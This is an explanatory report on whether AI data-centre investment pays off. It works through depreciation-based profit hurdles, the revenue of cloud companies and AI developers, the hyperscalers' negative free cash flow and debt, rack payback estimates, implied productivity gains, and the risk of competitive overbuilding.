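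State spending is also hard to count. Company totals leave out computing centres that local governments own, and TrendForce's nine companies include neither China's state-owned telecoms operators nor Huawei, so its total omits Horinger's $6.4 billion. Subsidies such as cheap land or electricity from a local government lower a company's costs and shift part of the project's real cost to public budgets. But adding government programmes to company capex can count the same project twice when a state fund pays for equipment that a company also reports.

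Chinese companies also spend abroad. TikTok's data centres in Norway and Finland count towards ByteDance's capex but are investment in the Nordic economies. Foreign companies also help to equip data centres in China. South Korea's exports to China rose by 154 per cent in the year to November, to $30.6 billion, more than its exports to the US, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). Some of the chips in those exports go into phones and other goods that China then exports, so the trade figures do not measure how many ended up in Chinese data centres.

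## The largest spenders: whether the investment pays

A data centre pays for itself if its profit covers both the yearly fall in its value and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. This gives a hurdle for any amount of spending:

yearly gross profit needed = spending × (depreciation rate + required return)

Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest $581 billion in AI in the United States in 2026. To pay off, that investment would need to generate about $145 billion a year in gross profit, meaning revenue minus running costs such as electricity and maintenance, before depreciation.

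### How the hurdle adds up

About two thirds of the money buys chips and other computing equipment, and one third buys buildings and power systems. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200 MW campus has this split, and Alphabet reported a similar one, almost 65 to 35, for its technical infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald. Equipment that lasts five years loses 20 per cent of its original cost each year, so to return 10 per cent it has to earn 30 per cent of its cost a year, or $116 billion on $387 billion. By the same calculation, buildings that last twenty years have to earn 15 per cent a year, or $29 billion on $194 billion.

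A 10 per cent return is a moderate assumption. Oracle's ten-year bonds yielded about 6.9 per cent in September, according to Morgan Stanley research reported by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, and shareholders expect more than lenders because they take more risk. The formula's result is slightly too high because it applies the return to the full original cost every year, even after investors have recovered part of their money. Equal yearly payments that repaid the whole sum with 10 per cent interest would be about $125 billion each.

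The table shows the gross profit needed each year on $581 billion of investment, in billions of dollars.

| Life of computing equipment | 7% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 180 | 197 | 226 |
| 4 years | 147 | 165 | 194 |
| 5 years | 128 | 145 | 174 |
| 6 years | 115 | 132 | 161 |

The hurdle depends more on how long the chips last than on the required return. Cutting their life from six years to three adds $65 billion to the hurdle, while raising the required return from 7 to 15 per cent adds $46 billion. Alphabet assumes a six-year life for servers in its accounts. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses 25 per cent of its value a year, which corresponds to a life of four years.

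Carpinelli and colleagues give reasons why AI chips might have short or long useful lives. Better chips arrive every year and make older ones less attractive, and constant heat may cause more failures. But owners can move older chips to less demanding work, and chip technology may be improving more slowly than it used to.

An optimistic assumption about chip life also makes a company look more profitable. Alphabet spent roughly $33 billion on servers and networking equipment in the third quarter. Depreciation on that equipment is $5.6 billion a year if spread over six years, and $8.3 billion if spread over four. If the equipment lasts four years but is depreciated over six, that one quarter's purchases will make Alphabet's yearly profit look almost $3 billion too high.

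The $145 billion hurdle covers only investment in the US, whereas cloud companies and AI developers report worldwide revenue. Goldman Sachs puts worldwide AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026, which gives a matching hurdle of about $250 billion a year. It puts the total since 2022 at $1.8 trillion by the end of this year, which raises the hurdle to as much as $450 billion a year. The roughly $800 billion invested before 2026 accounts for up to $200 billion of that.

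### What customers pay now

The industry's revenue is growing very fast, but none of the published figures measures gross profit from AI.

| | Latest figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure, worldwide | $119 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 | All cloud services, AI and ordinary |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | As above, one company |
| Anthropic | $81 billion a year, at October's pace | Sales of AI models and services |
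| OpenAI | About $50 billion a year, at November's pace | As above, without sales through cloud partners |
| Orders at four cloud companies | $2.5 trillion | Contracts for future years |

Worldwide cloud revenue reached $119 billion in a quarter, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. That was $29 billion more than a year earlier, or $116 billion at an annual rate. Only the increase is a reasonable guide to AI revenue, because ordinary services such as web hosting probably still bring in most of the total. Growth has since sped up at Google Cloud, whose revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*. That adds about $62 billion a year.

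Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest independent AI developers, had combined annualized revenue of about $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August (You and Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026). The latest figures add up to about $131 billion, with $81 billion for Anthropic as of October 31 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026) and about $50 billion for OpenAI through November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

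Revenue growth has slowed since the summer. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent in the third quarter, compared with 144 per cent in the second (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's annualised revenue did not change between September and November, and it was running nearly 20 per cent below its projections for the quarter.

Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, wrote in October that OpenAI's figure was also about $20 billion lower than earlier reports. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, attributes the gap to how the companies treat sales made through cloud partners. Anthropic includes them and OpenAI does not, so investors had raised OpenAI's figure to make the two comparable. Measured Anthropic's way, the combined total would be closer to $150 billion.

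### Dollars that appear twice

These figures overlap, so adding them up overstates what customers outside the industry pay. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic spends $60 of it on computing from Google. Anthropic's revenue is $100 and Google Cloud's is $60, which adds up to $160, but only the law firm's $100 comes from outside the industry. If Anthropic had signed a contract for the computing in advance, Google would also have listed the $60 among its orders, and adding that would bring the total to $220.

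Anthropic and OpenAI account for about $998 billion, or 40 per cent, of the $2.5 trillion of orders held by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence research reported in JRJ's *$5.8 Trillion Poured into AI* (2026), a Chinese news article. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud alone, according to its share-listing documents, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

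Orders are also spread over many years, so the total is a poor guide to whether the industry clears a yearly hurdle. Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing, but only $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That still averages more than $100 billion a year, well above its present revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) counts $213.8 billion in arrangements that are not firm, because they depend on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals, or because one side can terminate them.

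AI companies can also pay for computing with investors' money, which the cloud company counts as revenue even if the AI company has sold nothing. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But its revenue already covers most of its costs. In the third quarter, it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, after a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

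The cleanest test counts only what customers outside the industry pay. OpenAI and Anthropic's $131–150 billion is well short of the $200 billion a year that investment from before 2026 may need, and some of it has to pay for staff and research. But it leaves out the AI services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell directly and Meta's gains from better-targeted advertising, which the companies do not publish. The industry may therefore be close to covering the cost of the equipment it had installed by the end of 2025. To cover this year's investment as well, gross profit from AI would have to roughly double, and the investment planned for 2027 will increase the amount needed again.

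### Spending more than the business brings in

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business generates before capital expenditure (capex). In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated a record $542.9 billion and spent $556.9 billion on capex, according to Ehsan. This was the first time capex had exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. Free cash flow, the difference between the two, fell from $143.5 billion a year earlier to a deficit of $14 billion.

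The companies differ widely:

- **Alphabet** generated $42.3 billion in the third quarter and spent $51.4 billion, so its free cash flow was −$9.1 billion. It had already turned negative in the second quarter, as Kataria (2026) noted. A European Commission fine and a stock of chip systems for sale made the third quarter worse.
- **Meta and Amazon** also had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, by Fitzgerald's count.
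- **Microsoft** generated $58 billion and still had $18.6 billion left, but it expects capex to rise from $39 billion to more than $50 billion in the next quarter.

Shareholders have felt this first. The five companies cut share buybacks by 83 per cent, to $13.6 billion, in the first nine months. Alphabet bought back no shares, sold new ones and borrowed $29 billion. In October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bond sale since 2017.

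A good investment can produce negative free cash flow at first, because an expanding company pays for its data centres before they earn anything. The company could restore its cash flow by building less, but for now its spending depends partly on outside money. JRJ reports that since October analysts have raised their forecasts for the five companies' capex in 2026–2028 by $189 billion, but their forecasts for operating cash flow by only $102 billion. They expect net debt (debt minus cash) of $311 billion in 2027, up from the $231 billion they forecast in August.

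Net debt of $311 billion is manageable for companies of this size. Morgan Stanley expects their capex to exceed $1.2 trillion in 2027, but it also expects about $1 trillion of operating cash flow, so the debt would equal less than four months of that cash flow. Their commitments outside the balance sheet are much larger, at more than $3.1 trillion including those of the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom. That total includes $1.7 trillion of promised purchases and $1.1 trillion of leases that have not begun. Much of it will become capex or rent in later years, so adding it to the forecasts would again count the same money twice.

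Oracle looks the most exposed of the five. It has $261 billion of leases that have not begun, nearly three times the $90 billion of revenue it expects in its 2027 fiscal year. It has also started to finance capital spending with advance payments from customers. It received $4.6 billion of these in a recent quarter and has to record interest on them.

Lenders may not be able to see all the risk. Mark Habib of S&P Global Ratings warned in October that the hyperscalers might have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026). One reason is that a hyperscaler can keep a campus's debt in a separate company, as Meta did for Hyperion. Nvidia and Broadcom are now setting up similar companies that borrow to buy chips and lease them to AI developers that have no credit rating. The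 chip makers guarantee part of the chips' resale value, so if demand for AI fell, they would lose sales and have to pay on the guarantees at the same time.

In January economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, were already describing a shift from cash flow to debt. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) found that private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related firms. That was almost 8 per cent of all private credit, up from less than 1 per cent. The paper's definition of AI-related firms is broad and includes data analytics and cloud software companies.

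Lenders charged these firms about the same margin over the benchmark interest rate as other borrowers, 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.1. They therefore seemed to regard AI loans as ordinary risks, while shareholders paid prices that only exceptional profits would justify. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating future profits. Both groups could be right, though, because a lender gains nothing from a borrower's exceptional success. Aldasoro and colleagues considered the risks to financial stability moderate, but much of this year's borrowing came after their assessment.

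### The case for a one-year payback

The strongest evidence that the investment pays is the rent that cloud companies charge for AI computing. Carpinelli and colleagues compared list prices from October 2025 with the cost of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack costs $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and about $0.19 million a year to run. Renting one for a year cost about $6.6–6.7 million from CoreWeave or Amazon and $10.1 million from Oracle, or roughly $10.50–16 an hour per chip.

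On these numbers, a rack would earn back its cost in five to nine months. Carpinelli and colleagues put the payback period at around one year to allow for costs they could not measure. They list several:

- the cost of software and central staff
- time when the rack is idle or broken
- discounts on long-term contracts

Evidence supports the assumption of high use, because data centres were struggling to meet demand. The assumption that customers pay the list price is weaker, since the largest customers negotiate their own terms. Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which it says costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year contracts. Most of its future commitments are long-term, so the cloud companies will earn much less per chip from them than from short-term rentals.

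Short-term rents were still high in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs' leading indicators. The Carnegie Endowment estimates revenue at $24 billion a year per GW. At that rate, a campus that cost $26–41 billion per GW would pay for itself in 1.1–1.7 years, ignoring running costs.

Google's results suggest a slower payback. Alphabet's capex was $91 billion in 2025, and Google Cloud's annualized revenue was about $62 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Even if all of the extra revenue were profit, it would take about a year and a half to recover the $91 billion. The comparison is rough, because some of the capex supports Google's search engine and other products, and some of the revenue comes from ordinary software.

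Payback within two years would still be excellent for equipment that lasts five years, but the return depends on how rents change after the first year. Under the hurdle formula, a $4.5 million rack needs to earn about $1.1 million a year after running costs, or $1.3 million before them, which is only a fifth of the lowest list price from October 2025.

Suppose a company rents out a rack at half the list price, keeps it busy 80 per cent of the time and has to lower the rent by 30 per cent every year. Over five years, the income after running costs would be worth $5.2 million today at a 10 per cent discount rate. The building and power systems, with fifteen years left, would add $0.7 million, for a total of $5.9 million. The rack would make a profit of $1.4 million.

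| Fall in rent each year | Cost per rack | Value today | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $4.5 million (Carpinelli and colleagues) | $5.9 million | $1.4 million |
| 30% | $7 million (Van Nieuwerburgh) | $6.2 million | −$0.8 million |
| 50% | $4.5 million (Carpinelli and colleagues) | $4.3 million | −$0.2 million |

The same rents can therefore mean a profit or a loss, depending on what the data centre cost. Van Nieuwerburgh's rack is a newer model that should rent for somewhat more, which would narrow the loss. A company that bought at 2025 prices and rented out its racks immediately has probably done well. One that pays today's higher prices for memory and construction, and opens in 2028 when much more capacity will be available, has far less room for error.

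Short-term contracts add to the uncertainty. SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic under two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Either side can end them at 90 days' notice from early 2027. Anthropic expects to replace its short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. If many AI companies do the same, the short-term rents behind the one-year payback will fall.

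Carpinelli and colleagues point out that even a quick payback leaves investors little spare cash if the money has to go into replacement chips.

### What investment implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies' spending plans are sound and calculate how productive AI must become to justify them.

In their model, a company keeps adding capital until the last dollar earns only the required return plus depreciation, the same hurdle as above. Each additional dollar earns less than the one before, so a company with unchanged technology has no reason to expand. If AI becomes more productive, every dollar earns more, and the company expands until the return falls back to the hurdle. The most profitable amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so companies that want 2.7 times as much capital must expect productivity to be about 2.7 times as high.

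A simplified calculation shows where the number comes from. The five largest spenders invested $155 billion in 2022. If that spending only replaced the value their equipment lost, at 25 per cent a year, they had about $620 billion of capital. A year later, $465 billion of it would be left. Adding the $1,090 billion that Wachter and Wachter expect for 2027 would bring the total to $1,555 billion, 2.5 times the original amount. Their full calibration gives about 2.7.

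The 2.7-fold increase applies to the AI sector, which is still a small part of the economy. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the increase would add a total of about 5 percentage points to US growth by 2030. They take industry forecasts to suggest that companies also see a chance of further jumps. In their model, a jump of the same size has a 50 per cent chance in each of two years, and the extra growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points.

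The economist Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain, so the two estimates are not directly comparable, but they imply very different futures. Acemoglu started from the tasks that AI could do, while Wachter and Wachter started from what companies spend. If some of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI, the original AI capital was smaller and the implied jump is larger.

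### Rivals in a race

Spending does not imply productivity gains if companies invest to take business from each other. For example, suppose five companies compete for a market that will bring in $100 billion of profit before the cost of data centres, however much they spend. Each company's share of the market equals its share of total spending, and $20 billion of data centres would be enough to serve all the customers.

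In this market, each company does best by spending $16 billion. It gets a fifth of the market, worth $20 billion, and makes $4 billion. If it spent $8 billion, its share would fall to 11 per cent and its profit to about $3.1 billion. If it spent $24 billion, its profit would fall to about $3.3 billion. Together the companies spend $80 billion, four times what customers need. Every company has acted rationally, but an economist who looked only at the spending might conclude that the technology had become four times as productive.

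Real AI markets differ from this example because extra capacity serves extra customers, at least while computing is scarce. But companies still have reasons to fear falling behind. Carpinelli and colleagues describe how an AI company that builds too little loses users to competitors because its service becomes slow or unreliable, or its prices rise. A company with a profitable existing business, such as Google with search, may therefore accept a low return on new data centres to protect that business.

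The mistake could also be optimism, as in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter's figure of 2.7 is best read as a measure of what the companies are betting on. They assume that the last dollar invested only just pays off. This is cautious if AI companies face shortages, as they did in 2026, because that dollar then earns more than the hurdle rate. But by 2027 and 2028, when much of the new capacity opens, the race could matter more.

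### The return to the economy

A data centre's return to investors can differ greatly from its benefit to the wider economy. If a company pays $100 for an AI service that saves it $150 of work, it gains $50 that the data centre's owner does not receive. If competition then halves the price, the customer's gain rises to $100 and the owner may make a loss, although the service is just as useful. An owner can also earn a good return by winning customers from a rival while adding little to total output.

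Some of the gain is already going to customers. Anthropic's price reductions and contract discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its total revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Such cuts make it harder for investors to clear the hurdle but encourage more companies to use AI.

If US investment follows Goldman Sachs' forecasts, it will total about $2.4 trillion in 2026–2028. To earn a 10 per cent return at the same depreciation rates, the data centres would have to produce about $600 billion a year more than they cost to run, or roughly 1.7 per cent of GDP. Customers abroad could pay for part of that, which would count as US exports.

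Furman and economists at the Federal Reserve both saw little sign of an effect that large in 2026. Estevão (2026) noted in March, in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, that many companies were experimenting with AI but only a smaller group was using it at scale. Estevão expects the returns to level off quickly if use remains concentrated in a few large technology companies.

Official statistics may miss some of the gains. Companies often record the cost of training models and preparing data as a running expense, so GDP does not count it as investment. The early benefits of computers were also hard to find in the data. However, measurement problems can hide only part of an effect as large as 1.7 per cent of GDP. Much of that output would appear first in AI companies' sales, which are easy to observe and are currently too small for an effect of that size.

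Aldasoro and colleagues found little evidence that past investment booms led to faster growth over the following five years, even when new technology drove them, as in the 1990s. On average, GDP growth was more than 1 percentage point lower in the year after a boom than during it. Their comparison covers only a handful of booms, most of them in mining, oil and property, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a technology that could change how most people work.

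Timing may be the main problem for investors. Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity across the economy, because companies first had to train workers and reorganise their work. AI is spreading faster than either, but a chip installed in 2026 has only about five years to earn back its cost. If most companies need ten years to adapt, the economy could eventually gain a lot from AI while the investors who paid for the first generation of chips lose money.
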